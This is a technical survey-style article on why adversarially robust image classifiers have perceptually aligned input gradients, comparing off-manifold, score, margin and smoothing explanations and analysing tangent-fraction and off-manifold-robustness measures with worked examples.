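# Measuring whether classifier gradients follow the data manifold or the score of the data

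## Robust classifiers' gradients and four explanations of them

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and outputs a number for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "ship". In a neural network, the last layer produces one raw value per class, called the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Because the whole computation is differentiable, one can calculate how fast any output changes as a given pixel value increases. The input gradient is the list of these rates of change for one output, with one entry per pixel value. It has the same shape as the image, so one can display it as a picture.

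When displayed as an image, an ordinary classifier's input gradient looks like noise. If the classifier has been trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input, and the input is a photograph of a dog, the dog is visible in its gradient. The training objective contains no term that rewards this. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ on where the gradient points in the space of all possible images.

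The "output" that authors differentiate may be a logit, the log-probability log p(y|x) of a class y given the image x, or the training loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, equals −log p(y|x) for the correct class y, so its gradient is the gradient of the log-probability (the posterior gradient) with the sign reversed. The gradient of a logit is generally a different vector.

### Three ways to make a classifier robust

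Small changes to an image can make an ordinary classifier fail. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, attacked a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.39% of the original images correctly, but only 0.12% after an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

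Adversarial training counters this by training on the worst perturbation of each image that an attack can find within a fixed distance:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, δ is the perturbation, 𝓛 is the loss, and the radius ε is the largest allowed size of δ, measured as either its Euclidean length or the largest change to any one pixel value. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so an attack approximates it by repeatedly moving the image a little in the direction that raises the loss and pulling it back within the allowed distance if it falls outside. This procedure is usually called projected gradient descent. For each batch, the training algorithm then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

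Randomized smoothing works by averaging. It takes a base network f and replaces its output at x by the mean output over noisy copies of x:

$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,s^2 I)}\big[f(x+u)\big]$$

where s is the standard deviation of the added Gaussian noise. In practice one averages over a finite number of noise draws. The method comes with a guarantee that adversarial training lacks: from the smoothed outputs at x one can compute a Euclidean distance within which no perturbation changes the predicted class. The base network usually trains on noisy images too.

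Gradient-norm regularisation penalises the gradient directly by training the classifier to minimise 𝓛 + λ‖∇ₓ𝓛‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ross and Doshi-Velez trace the idea to Drucker and Le Cun, who introduced it as "double backpropagation" in 1992, long before adversarial attacks became a concern.

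None of these methods specifies which directions in pixel space lead to realistic images, so a structured gradient needs an explanation. The penalty on the gradient's length, for example, is the same for two gradients of equal length, even if one traces a dog's ear and the other is random speckle.

### The first observations

Ross and Doshi-Velez, working with small greyscale images of digits, house numbers and letters, displayed the gradient (up to sign) of the log-probability averaged over all classes. Networks trained with a gradient penalty gave smoother pictures that made more intuitive sense as reasons for the prediction, though Ross and Doshi-Velez made no quantitative claim for this. In a related pilot study, 11 people judged what handwritten digits showed after an attack had altered them until a network predicted some other digit. They saw the attack's target digit in 16.4% of the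 images made against a gradient-regularised network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. In the paper's pictures, adversarially trained networks had only slightly clearer gradients than ordinary ones, possibly because the adversarial training was weak, with a single attack step per image and clean images mixed in.

The report that drew wide attention came a year later, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which appeared at a conference in 2019. The paper used the stronger multi-step attack and datasets up to a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss after only scaling and clipping it. The gradient had no coherent pattern for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks it followed edges and other features that a person would pick out.

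Tsipras and colleagues then followed the gradient much further than any attack used in training. For networks trained on the ImageNet subset at a Euclidean radius of 1, they used perturbations of length 40. Against a robust network, such a perturbation gave the image recognisable traits of another class, while against an ordinary network it produced a noisy version of the original. They called these experiments exploratory and suggested that, because people do not react to small pixel changes, a network forced to ignore such changes ends up closer to human vision. This is plausible, but it does not specify which direction the gradient should take.

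Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the observation to generate images. They sampled a blurry starting image from a Gaussian distribution fitted to one class, then changed its pixels step by step to lower the loss for that class, staying within a set distance of the starting image. One adversarially trained classifier, with no separate generator, produced recognisable images from ImageNet's thousand classes. It also filled in missing regions, sharpened low-resolution pictures and turned sketches into images resembling photographs.

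The robust classifier's images scored 259.0 on the Inception Score, which is based on how confidently another classifier recognises generated images, while BigGAN, a dedicated image generator, scored 233.1. This measure favours the robust classifier because images made to raise one classifier's confidence tend to raise another's too, as Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and where lower is better, the robust classifier scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. The classifier was only 45% accurate, so it did not need high accuracy to produce good images.

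These results might have been specific to adversarial training, so Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeated the image-generation experiments with randomized smoothing. At each step they averaged the gradient of the target class's logit over 20 noisy copies of the image. The resulting images again resembled the target class but often lacked global coherence. For example, a synthesised solar dish appeared as several overlapping dishes. Using more smoothing noise tended to produce one whole object, while using less scattered fragments of the object over the image. They judged all the results by eye.

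In their main experiments, Kaur and colleagues added noise both when training the base network and when averaging. Zhu and colleagues later added noise only in training. An otherwise ordinary classifier trained with strong noise generated recognisable cars, birds and ships, while one trained with noise a third as strong generated hardly anything recognisable, although their accuracy on clean images was almost the same. Some of the effect therefore does not require averaging during generation, although the quality of the images was modest.

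Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested whether training for aligned gradients makes a classifier robust. They trained a classifier, without perturbed images, to have gradients that pointed along reference directions towards each class. Some of these directions came from a generative model. The classifier became substantially more robust than an ordinarily trained one, so the link between aligned gradients and robustness is not a one-way side effect of training on attacks.

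### Three phenomena under one name

The usual name for these findings is "perceptually aligned gradients". Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, credit Kaur and colleagues with coining it and point out that it has come to cover three different things:

- A single gradient, computed at a real image, highlights regions that matter to the classification and passes over the rest.
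- Repeated steps along the gradient of a chosen class turn the starting image into a picture of that class.
- SmoothGrad maps look sharper than plain gradients. SmoothGrad is a visualisation method that Smilkov and colleagues published in 2017. It averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of one image.

The three are related. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input gives the gradient of the averaged output, so a SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a randomly smoothed classifier, up to sampling error. But evidence for one need not apply to another. A generated image is the sum of many gradients taken at different points, most of them far from any real photograph, and it could look coherent even if each gradient were hard to interpret on its own.

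Authors also switch between them. Ganz and colleagues define the property by whether a person can see meaning in the gradient, but test for it by running a large targeted attack and looking at the resulting image. They wrote in 2023 that no quantitative measure of the property existed. Below, perceptually aligned gradients are input gradients in which people recognise features of the object or of the target class. Image generation counts as separate evidence.

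### Manifold, tangent space and score

The competing explanations use a few geometrical terms, which one example can illustrate. If images had only three pixels, each image would be a point in three-dimensional space, with one coordinate per pixel. Most points would be meaningless as images, and the realistic ones would lie on a thin curved sheet.

The sheet represents the data manifold, the low-dimensional curved surface in pixel space near which natural images are assumed to lie. Its dimension k is 2 here, and the number of pixel values d is 3. At any point on the sheet, the directions that lie flat against it form the tangent space, and a small step along any of them leads to another realistic image. The directions perpendicular to the tangent space form the normal space, and a step along any of these leaves the sheet. Any gradient is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part. For real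 photographs, d runs into the thousands and k is presumably far smaller, so the normal space has nearly all the dimensions and a random direction lies almost entirely within it.

The score is the gradient of the data's log density with respect to position, so it points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. In a dataset of cats and dogs, the conditional score for cats uses the density of cat images alone, and the unconditional score uses the density of all the images. Data on an infinitely thin manifold has no usable density in the surrounding space, so one first blurs it with Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation σ is the noise level. Diffusion models, which are generative models trained to remove noise from images, estimate the score of this blurred data.

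The Bayes-optimal classifier outputs the true class probabilities of the data distribution: at each point, the share of the dust that is red. When the classes are equally common, this is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)}{\sum_{j}p(x\mid j)}$$

No one has this classifier for natural photographs. There is no data off the data manifold, so the classifier's output there depends on how one chooses to blur the data.

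### Four accounts of where the gradient points

On the off-manifold account, a robust classifier's gradient lies close to the tangent space of the data manifold. Robust training flattens the output along normal directions first, because real images never vary in those directions and ignoring them doesn't reduce accuracy. The gradient that remains is mostly tangent to the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues propose this explanation, but refine it by replacing the data manifold with the manifold of the signal, the part of the image that carries information about its class. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) had earlier proposed, in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, that gradient-based explanations make more sense to people the more closely they align with the tangent space.

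On the score account, the gradient of a class's logit approximates the conditional score of that class. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) interpret logits as log densities up to a constant, so every classifier contains an implicit model of each class's images. They conjectured that adversarial training has a similar effect to fitting this implicit model to the data. Zhu and colleagues express the same idea in terms of energy, defined as the negative of the logit. They argue that adversarial training makes the energy low and flat around real images, and that lowering the energy by following its gradient produces realistic images.

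Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) give the margin explanation in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. They argue that the gradient of the predicted class's logit aligns more closely with the input image as the image's distance to the nearest decision boundary grows. This explanation involves neither a manifold nor a density. The relation is exact for a linear two-class classifier without an offset, because the distance equals ‖x‖·|cos α|, where α is the angle between the image x and the gradient. For neural networks, they claim only that the relation holds on average.

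According to the smoothing account, an ordinary gradient is the sum of a part that varies slowly from point to point, which people can read, and an erratic part that cancels when averaged over a neighbourhood. Robust training would build that averaging into the network. Ross and Doshi-Velez explain SmoothGrad in a similar way, saying that it examines the gradient over longer distances because the network's behaviour close up may be noisy. Kaur and colleagues' findings under randomized smoothing fit the account well, though they left the cause open.

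### What could tell them apart

Looking at gradients can't tell us which of these explanations is right, because each was proposed to explain why the gradients look as they do. But each gives us something to compare a gradient with: the tangent space, the score, the image itself, or the gradient's average over noisy copies of the image. For example, we can compute the tangent fraction, which is the length of the gradient's projection onto the tangent space divided by the gradient's full length.

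The comparisons are not independent. Bordt and colleagues prove that if the data spread uniformly around a low-dimensional manifold, a classifier whose implicit density matches the true one also has gradients aligned with the tangent space. In that case, a high tangent fraction would support the score account as much as the off-manifold account. The tangent space and score of natural images are also unknown, so an experimenter has to estimate both with other neural networks, which make errors of their own. Distinguishing the accounts therefore requires measurements whose results would differ depending on which account is true.

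## Which gradient is measured: logits, log-probabilities or loss

Studies that compare a classifier's gradient with the tangent space or the score differ in which output they differentiate. Tsipras et al., for example, used the loss, while Etmann et al. and Kaur et al. used logits. Most authors call the result "the input gradient" whichever they use. The choice matters because two networks that give every image the same class probabilities can have logit gradients that point in unrelated directions.

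### From logits to log-probabilities

Write f_j(x) for the logit of class j. The softmax divides exp f_y(x) by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so the log-probability of class y is

$$\log p(y\mid x)=f_y(x)-\log\sum_j \exp f_j(x)$$

Differentiating the last term gives each logit's gradient weighted by that class's probability. The posterior gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x f_y(x)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x f_j(x)$$

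The log-probability gradient for class y is that class's logit gradient minus the probability-weighted mean of all the logit gradients. Anything that raises all the logits equally therefore cancels. If a classifier has only the classes "cat" and "dog", and brightening the sky in a photograph raises both logits by the same amount, the sky appears in both logit gradients but in neither log-probability gradient.

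For the correct class, the loss gradient differs from the posterior gradient only in sign. The gradient of the probability p(y|x), without the logarithm, is the posterior gradient multiplied by p(y|x), so it has the same direction. These three gradients, unlike the logit gradient, are interchangeable for any measure that ignores length and sign, such as the tangent fraction.

There is still a practical argument for using logits. The posterior gradient for class y is a sum over the rival classes j, each contributing p(j|x) times the difference between the logit gradients of y and j. The weights add up to 1 − p(y|x), so on an image that the network classifies with 99.9% confidence, the posterior gradient is only a thousandth of the weighted average difference between the logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that noise left over from training can easily dominate a loss gradient this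 small.

### The same gradient from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x). The class frequency p(y) does not depend on the image, so its gradient is zero and

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

For a Bayes-optimal classifier, the input gradient of a class's log-probability is the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score. Ganz and colleagues use this identity to obtain reference directions from a diffusion model's scores for noisy images. They apply the result to clean images by assuming that moderate noise leaves the class probabilities roughly unchanged.

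The two formulas have the same structure. The density of all the data is a mixture of the class densities, so its score is the mean of the conditional scores, weighted by p(j|x). The posterior gradient is therefore one class's conditional score minus the weighted mean over all classes.

For a slightly grainy photograph of a dog, the conditional score for dogs and the unconditional score both point partly towards removing the grain, because clean photographs are more common than grainy ones. Subtracting the unconditional score from the conditional score cancels this shared part and leaves only the changes that make the picture more typical of dogs than of images in general. "The gradient approximates the score" can therefore mean two different things. One is that the gradient of the log-posterior equals this difference of scores, which is exactly true for a Bayes-optimal classifier wherever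 the densities exist. The other is that the gradient of a logit equals the conditional score, which can be false even for a perfect classifier.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret show that a classifier's logit gradients can change while its class probabilities stay the same. Adding any differentiable function g(x) of the image x to every logit f_j(x) multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp g(x), which cancels. Every class probability therefore stays the same at every possible image, as do the accuracy, the loss and the loss gradient, but every logit gradient changes by the gradient of g.

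The logit gradient is arbitrary because g is arbitrary. If g(x) is a large multiple of the dot product between x and a picture of a giraffe, a giraffe appears in the logit gradient of every class on every image. Setting g to −f₁ makes the first logit zero everywhere, so its gradient is zero too. Setting g to minus the log of the summed exponentials turns the logits into log-probabilities, so their gradients become posterior gradients. Averaging logits over noisy copies of the input, as in randomized smoothing, does not remove the problem because it only replaces g with a blurred version of g.

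### Whether robust training removes the freedom

The loss in adversarial training depends on an attack that follows the network's gradients. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) therefore argue, in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, that any change to a robust model's gradients, including the one that Srinivas and Fleuret describe, would necessarily affect its predictions and its training loss. Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, cite them and call the gradients of robust classifiers "resistant to arbitrary manipulation" for the same reason.

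The argument fails for the change it describes, which adds the same function g to every logit. A network with logits f_j and one with logits f_j + g give the same probabilities at every perturbed image x + δ, so they have the same loss and the same loss gradient. An attack that starts from the same point therefore takes the same steps against both and ends at the same perturbation, which makes their adversarial loss and their accuracy under attack identical. The same is true of attacks that maximise the difference between two logits, since g cancels there as well. So a robust classifier can also have a giraffe in all its logit gradients.

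This doesn't affect either paper's method, because both use gradients that the shift doesn't change. Kawar and colleagues steer a diffusion model towards a chosen class with the posterior gradient of a classifier trained on noisy images. Bojan and colleagues work with flow models, which turn noise into images by following a learned velocity field. They train a classifier to distinguish points on the model's own path from points on a path traced backwards from real images. They then move samples along the gradient of the log of the classifier's output.

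Robust training helped in both cases. On ImageNet, Kawar and colleagues' robust classifier improved the Fréchet Inception Distance from 2.97 to 2.85, with each classifier at its own best guidance strength. In a survey of 200 image pairs, most raters with a preference chose the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. Bojan and colleagues found that without adversarial training, further correction steps helped only erratically. But they also used a loss term that directly trained the classifier's gradient to point from a noisy sample back to the original. Without that term, the gradients were small and further steps brought no improvement. So adversarial training changes posterior gradients usefully, but not for the reason these papers give.

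One such reason concerns the gradient's length. For a small Euclidean radius ε, the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus ε times the length of the loss gradient, so adversarial training discourages long posterior gradients. But it does not strictly constrain the gradient at any single point. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a rapid, shallow sine wave to the loss. A wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes both the loss and the exact worst-case loss within any radius by at most 0.001, but it can change the slope along each pixel by 10. A real attack might behave differently, since it follows the slopes and could get stuck at one of the wave's local maxima. Unlike the shift, the wave slightly changes the probabilities, and averaging over noise would remove most of it.

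In practice, the optimiser and the architecture determine g, rather than the loss. Most classifiers compute each logit as the dot product of a weight vector w_j with a shared feature vector, plus a constant. The derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits always add up to zero, so a plain gradient-descent step leaves the sum of the w_j unchanged. Weight decay, a common method that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, then drives this sum towards zero. (Optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, break the exact cancellation.) The logit gradients of a network trained with plain gradient descent and weight decay therefore average to nearly zero over the classes, with or without adversarial training. True conditional scores generally don't, because they share a common part, like the removal of grain above, so the logit gradients of such a network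 cannot all equal the conditional scores.

### Reading logits as log densities

The score account needs a reason to connect logits with densities. Srinivas and Fleuret take theirs from earlier work, including a 2020 paper by Grathwohl and colleagues, *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model and You Should Treat It Like One*. One defines a joint density over images and classes from the logits:

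$$p_\theta(x,y)=\frac{\exp f_y(x)}{Z}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the total probability one. Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives back the usual softmax probabilities, so the definition is consistent with the classifier. The logit gradient of class y is then the conditional score of this implicit density, and the probability-weighted mean of the logit gradients is its unconditional score.

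Under this reading, g describes how common an image x is overall, because adding g to all the logits multiplies the implicit density of x by exp g(x), up to a constant, without changing the class probabilities. Cross-entropy measures only how well the network predicts the label of a given image, so it contains no information about how common the image is.

This reading requires Z to be finite. That can fail if the logits grow without limit in some direction, but restricting pixel values to their legal range solves the problem. Srinivas and Fleuret also assume that all classes are equally common, which has no effect on the gradients. A more important assumption is that the implicit density resembles the density of real images, and ordinary training includes no term to enforce this. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Srinivas and Fleuret's ordinarily trained network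 assigned higher implicit densities to noisy images than to real ones.

They then added such a term using score matching, a technique that fits the gradient of a log density to data without computing Z. To test the result, they generated images by following the logit gradients and had a separately trained classifier label them. That classifier recognised the intended class in 72.75% of images from the score-matched network, compared with 59.47% for the ordinary network and 16.40% for one trained to make the implicit density worse. Score matching lowered the network's own accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%.

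This supports the idea that a better implicit density improves the gradients. However, a network trained with only a penalty on gradient length did better still, at 80.07%, and lost less accuracy. Srinivas and Fleuret take this to mean that the penalty leads the network to model the density implicitly. It could equally mean that both methods smooth the logits and that this smoothness makes the images cleaner, as the smoothing account predicts.

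### Two pixels and two classes

A small example shows how much depends on the choice of output. Images have two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and belong to one of two equally common classes, A and B. In both classes, x₁ follows a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, but its mean is 1 in class A and −1 in class B. The second pixel, x₂, has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 in both classes, so it carries no information about the class. The data therefore lie close to the x₁ axis, which serves as the data manifold.

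At the image (1, 0.1), the true probability of class A is 1/(1 + exp(−2x₁)), or 0.881. The conditional score of A is (0, −10), because x₁ is at the class mean and x₂ is one standard deviation above its mean. The conditional score of B is (−2, −10). Weighting these scores by 0.881 and 0.119 gives an unconditional score of about (−0.238, −10). The posterior gradient of A is its conditional score minus the unconditional score, or (0.238, 0), which is perpendicular to the conditional score.

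The three classifiers below are all Bayes-optimal and differ only in g.

| Logits of A and B | Gradient of A's logit | Its tangent fraction | Its cosine with the conditional score of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and −x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ + 5x₂ and −x₁ + 5x₂ | (1, 5) | 0.20 | −0.98 |
| Log densities of A and B | (0, −10) | 0 | 1 |

Logit gradients would perfectly support the off-manifold account in the first classifier and the score account in the third, but would fit neither account in the second. Yet an attacker could not distinguish the three classifiers by their predictions, and their posterior gradients are identical, with a tangent fraction of 1.

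### What each study differentiated

Results about logit gradients therefore partly reflect how the network was trained, including its optimiser and weight decay. They can still be informative, as long as they aren't attributed to robustness alone. Bordt and colleagues take the gradient of the predicted class's logit, so their tangent fractions depend on g. Srinivas and colleagues define the network's outputs as class probabilities, which g does not affect. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) uses the loss gradient as a map of which pixels matter, and notes that earlier quantitative work on such maps had used logit gradients and their variants.

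Ganz and colleagues mix the two conventions. Their training term rewards a high cosine similarity between each class's logit gradient and a reference direction, which in their score-based version is an estimate of the posterior gradient. Because the term acts on the logits directly, it restricts g. If the gradients matched exactly in length as well as direction, the logits would equal the log-probabilities up to a constant. The implicit density would then be the same for every image, so the ideal classifier by this standard would be useless as a density model. The classifiers that Ganz and colleagues trained do, however, have perceptually aligned gradients.

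| Study | Output differentiated | Does adding g to all logits change the gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Doshi-Velez | Log-probability, averaged over all classes | No |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Loss | No |
| Santurkar and colleagues | Loss for the target class | No |
| *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* | Loss | No |
| Etmann and colleagues | Logit of the predicted class | Yes |
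| Kaur and colleagues | Logit of the target class, averaged over noise | Yes |
| Srinivas and Fleuret | Logit of one class, usually the correct one | Yes |
| Bordt and colleagues | Logit of the predicted class | Yes |
| Kawar and colleagues | Log-probability of the target class | No |
| Ganz and colleagues | Logit of every class, fitted to reference directions | Yes, but the training term penalises the change |
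| Srinivas and colleagues | One output, defined as a class probability | No, on that definition |
| Bojan and colleagues | Log of the classifier's output | No |

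## The share of a gradient that lies in the tangent space

The off-manifold account predicts a high tangent fraction for robust classifiers. To write the fraction as a formula, let v be the gradient of some output f at the image x, and let P be the matrix that projects any vector onto the tangent space at x. The tangent fraction is then

$$t=\frac{\|Pv\|}{\|v\|}$$

The fraction t is 1 if the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if the gradient is perpendicular to it. t is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the tangent space, so a fraction of 0.68 means an angle of 47 degrees and a fraction of 0.31 means an angle of 72 degrees. Multiplying the gradient by a constant leaves t unchanged, so t does not measure the network's overall sensitivity.

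Bordt and colleagues use this measure. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) also use it, under the name "alignment score", in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* to study attacks that reconstruct faces from a trained face-recognition network. The tangent directions usually come from a generative model, as the derivatives of the generated image with respect to each of the model's k input numbers. Peng and colleagues point out that if these derivatives are the columns of a matrix J, then JJᵀv lies in the tangent space but has the wrong length unless the columns are orthonormal, meaning perpendicular to each other and of length one. They therefore replace the columns with an orthonormal basis U of the same space and set P = UUᵀ.

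### What a random vector scores

Even a vector unrelated to the data has some tangent part. Suppose we use d perpendicular axes, the first k of which span the tangent space. For a vector pointing in a random direction, the squared coordinates, divided by the squared length, add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each of these shares is 1/d on average. The tangent part includes k of them, so the average of t² is exactly k/d, and a typical value of t is about √(k/d).

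With k = 10 and d = 1024, the dimensions of a set of generated digit images, this gives 0.099. The average of t itself is slightly lower, at 0.096, because the square root of an average exceeds the average square root. The standard deviation of t is 0.022. On these images, Bordt and colleagues measured average fractions of 0.31 for an ordinary network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one. Even a single gradient with a fraction of 0.31 would be about ten standard deviations above chance.

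### Two definitions of one quantity

Srinivas and colleagues measure the alignment of a gradient by the share of its squared length that is normal to the manifold, ‖v − Pv‖²/‖v‖². The tangent and normal parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras this share equals 1 − t², where t is the tangent fraction. It is 0.90 for t = 0.31, 0.54 for t = 0.68, and 0.99 for a random vector.

They define off-manifold robustness without mentioning gradients. Add Gaussian noise u with standard deviation s to every pixel value and record the squared change in the output. Then remove the tangent part of the noise, leaving (I − P)u, where I is the identity matrix, and record the squared change again. The ratio of the two averages is

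$$\rho(s)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+(I-P)u)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}$$

A low ratio means that the normal part of the noise causes little of the total change. The theorem of Srinivas and colleagues is that ρ(s) approaches 1 − t² as s goes to zero, for any smooth f whose gradient at x isn't zero. The proof takes four steps:

1. For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately the dot product v·u. The error is of the order of ‖u‖².
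2. The average of (v·u)² is vᵀ𝔼[uuᵀ]v. The noise in different pixels is independent and has variance s², so 𝔼[uuᵀ] = s²I and the average is s²‖v‖².
3. For the normal noise, v·(I − P)u equals (I − P)v·u, because a projection matrix is symmetric. The calculation in step 2 then gives s²‖(I − P)v‖².
4. Dividing the result of step 3 by that of step 2 cancels s² and leaves ‖(I − P)v‖²/‖v‖², which is 1 − t². The errors from step 1 shrink faster than s², so they vanish in the limit.

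If someone plotted ρ at very small noise against t for fifty networks, all the points for a given image would fall on the curve ρ = 1 − t², whether the networks were robust, ordinary or untrained. This correlation is an identity, so it provides no evidence that one property causes the other. It isn't evidence about the data manifold either, because the proof doesn't require P to project onto a tangent space and would still hold if P projected onto ten arbitrary pixels.

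At small noise, saying that a model is robust off the manifold and saying that its input gradients lie approximately on the manifold are two descriptions of the same fact. Srinivas and colleagues make the first sound like a cause of the second when they write in their abstract that off-manifold robustness "leads input gradients to lie approximately on the data manifold". This objection doesn't apply to their other correlation, between off-manifold robustness and the perceptual similarity of gradients to a diffusion model's score, because that correlation doesn't follow from the definitions.

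For linear models, Srinivas and colleagues give a causal explanation of why training would shrink the normal part of the gradient. In their setup, the model is f(x) = w·x, the data lie on a linear subspace, and training minimizes squared error plus λ‖w‖². The part of w normal to the subspace doesn't affect predictions on the data but adds to the penalty, so the optimal w has no normal part. The gradient of f is w, so t = 1. Without the penalty, gradient descent would leave the normal part at its random starting value, because every update is a combination of data points.

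For deep networks, they argue by analogy. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient v splits into ‖Pv‖² + ‖(I − P)v‖², where P projects onto the tangent space, and only reducing the tangent term conflicts with accuracy. They acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training produces off-manifold robustness this way.

### Sensitivity per dimension

A tangent fraction of 0.31 sounds low and one of 0.68 moderate, but the tangent space has only 10 of the 1,024 dimensions. A fairer comparison divides the squared length of each part by the number of dimensions it is spread over:

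$$R=\frac{\|Pv\|^2/k}{\|(I-P)v\|^2/(d-k)}=\frac{t^2}{1-t^2}\cdot\frac{d-k}{k}$$

R is the ratio of the squared sensitivity along an average tangent direction to that along an average normal one. For a gradient with a tangent fraction of 0.31, 9.6% of the squared length is tangent, or 0.96% for each of the 10 tangent dimensions. The other 90.4% is spread over 1,014 normal dimensions, at 0.089% each, so R is about 11. For a fraction of 0.68, the shares are 4.6% per tangent dimension and 0.053% per normal dimension, so R is about 87.

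Even at 0.68, 54% of the squared length is normal. If a gradient like this looks like a digit, it does so despite the fact that most of its squared length consists of changes that lead away from realistic digits. (Both fractions are averages over images. The average of t² exceeds the square of the average t, so the average normal share over all the images is somewhat lower than 54%.)

Whether a network counts as more robust off the manifold than on it depends on which of these measures is used. With Gaussian noise on all pixels, the normal part of the noise has 9.4 times as much effect as the tangent part at t = 0.31, and 1.2 times as much at t = 0.68, because the normal part is much longer. When tangent and normal perturbations have equal length, the tangent ones have the larger effect at both values of t. Srinivas and colleagues define off-manifold robustness with Gaussian noise, but their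 experiments use perturbations of a fixed size, which give an estimate of R rather than ρ if they are small enough. R and ρ rank networks in the same order when k and d are fixed, but only R has a natural dividing line at 1.

### Larger noise and curved manifolds

The theorem holds only in the limit of small noise, and in high dimensions the noise has to be very small before it applies. Take a function that rises with slope 1 along one tangent direction and curves upwards along every normal direction, with second derivative 1. On the manifold its gradient is entirely tangent, so t = 1 and the theorem gives ρ = 0. But Gaussian noise also raises the function by half the squared length of the noise's normal component, which adds up over all 1,014 normal directions. The normal noise accounts for half of the total response once s reaches 0.002, or half a grey level on the usual scale from 0 to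 255. A network can therefore have an entirely tangent gradient and still not be robust to ordinary amounts of off-manifold noise.

The mismatch can also go the other way. If the sine wave of Srinivas and Fleuret runs along normal directions, its steep slopes make t low, but its small amplitude also keeps ρ low at moderate noise. Off-manifold robustness measured with larger perturbations describes something closer to a smoothed version of the network. A correlation between this robustness and the tangent fraction is then a real finding, but a weak one if the noise is small enough for the identity to hold approximately.

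On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues found that networks with little or no robust training respond more to normal perturbations than to tangent ones of the same size. If this also holds for very small perturbations, R would be below 1 and the tangent fraction below chance. But Bordt and colleagues measured tangent fractions above chance for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images passed through an autoencoder. The size of the perturbations may explain the conflict, but the two studies also differ in their networks, autoencoders and choice of output.

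Curvature of the manifold itself causes a separate problem. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) describes the manifold by a function D that turns k coordinates z into an image, and approximates it near z by a flat plane:

$$D(z+\delta)\approx D(z)+J_D(z)\,\delta$$

where J_D is the matrix of derivatives of D. For example, one realistic change to a handwritten digit is to slide it to the right. The corresponding tangent direction is a picture that is bright along one edge of each stroke and dark along the other. Adding a little of it moves the digit by a fraction of a pixel. Adding a lot doesn't move the digit further; it gives the same digit heavy outlines, which is no longer a realistic image. So a large "tangent" perturbation partly leaves the manifold, and a large normal one can land on another part of it.

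Srinivas and colleagues point out that flatter manifolds tolerate larger noise, and they expect image manifolds to be fairly smooth. In support, they cite Shao and colleagues, who found mostly low curvature in the manifolds that deep generative models produce. Those manifolds may well be smoother than the manifold of real photographs.

### Why a high fraction is not enough

A random direction in the tangent space, chosen without looking at the classifier, has a tangent fraction of 1. Bordt and colleagues use this example to argue that alignment with the tangent space can only be a necessary condition for a good explanation. The random vector looks structured because every tangent direction does, but it would stay the same if all the network's weights were replaced with random numbers, so it can't show which features the network uses.

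Peng and colleagues raised the fraction of a face-recognition network's gradient that lies in the tangent space by fine-tuning the network with an extra term that rewards tangent gradients. They used k = 256 and d = 12,288, for which the chance value is 0.144.

| Network | Tangent fraction | Accuracy | Success of the reconstruction attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% |
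| Fine-tuned, model A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| Fine-tuned, model B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| Fine-tuned, model C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

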